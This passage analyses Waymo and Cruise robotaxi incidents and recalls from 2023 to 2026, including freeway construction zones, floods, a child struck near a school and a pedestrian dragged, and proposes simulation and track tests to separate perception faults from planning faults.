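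On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had been adequate. It found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the correction was complete. This doesn't mean the correction made matters worse, because the fault had existed for only about two months beforehand and NHTSA counted incidents over a longer period afterwards. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. To judge the correction, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

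### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributed the fault to failing to recognise the zone (a perception failure), giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a decision failure), or both.

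A tester could separate perception faults from planning faults by giving the planner a correct description of the closure in simulation. If the car still enters the closure, the planner is at fault. Track tests with different layouts of cones and signs could then test perception. Both kinds of test should include traffic approaching fast from behind, since the competing hazards seem to have been part of the problem.

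Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. It had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It has recalled 4,488 vehicles and is still working on a final remedy.

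Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day because they ran the same software. If one robotaxi misreads a row of cones, others in its fleet will do the same wherever the conditions recur, whereas a human driver's mistake is usually limited to that driver. One incident is therefore enough reason to restrict every car until engineers understand it.

### Floods, chains and police officers

The flooded-road recall involved a clearer decision failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed but kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive. Simulating floods at a range of speeds could have revealed the fault, because the car stopped properly only if the planner treated water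 that might be too deep as a reason to stop.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes an earlier recall of 1,212 vehicles that might hit chains, gates and similar barriers. A hanging chain reflects few lidar pulses, so perception is the first cause to suspect. A track test with chains of different thickness and colour would be a cheap way to check this.

The second recall of November 2026 covered cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected the software before filing the recall. Investigators haven't published whether the cars misread the gestures or recognised them and moved anyway. A tester could find out by having an actor in uniform signal the car to stay stopped for varying lengths of time, then comparing the perception system's output with the planner's decisions.

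### The child in Santa Monica

When a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old near a school in January 2026, its sensing and perception appear to have worked. According to a Waymo statement quoted by Education Week (2026), the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle. It is unclear whether the planner had chosen a suitable speed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, and plans to examine whether it follows posted speed limits there (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

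NHTSA first reported that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later found from video that she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of that car. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The automated vehicle was travelling at 17 mph when it began to brake, so it had probably left the 15 mph zone about two seconds before the collision.

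A simulation or track test with a dummy stepping out of a school queue would have shown the risk. The developer would then have had to choose an acceptable speed, which the test can't determine, and defend that choice in the safety case.

After the collision the car stopped almost at once and stayed there. A remote assistant called the emergency services, then directed the car to the kerb.

### Cruise, October 2023

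In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and making her injuries worse. In its recall report that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had therefore moved the car out of traffic.

Perception failed first. The system was wrong about what the car had hit and where the pedestrian was, and its decision to pull over followed from that error. Pulling over is a normal fallback, and an assessor who checked only that the car could reach the roadside would have approved it. A hazard analysis of when pulling over could be dangerous might have exposed the problem, as might a track test that ended with a dummy under the car.

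California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, and in 2024 NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for omitting from its crash reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A regulator that monitors a fleet through the company's summaries can miss the most important part of a crash, so it needs the right to obtain the original video and sensor logs.
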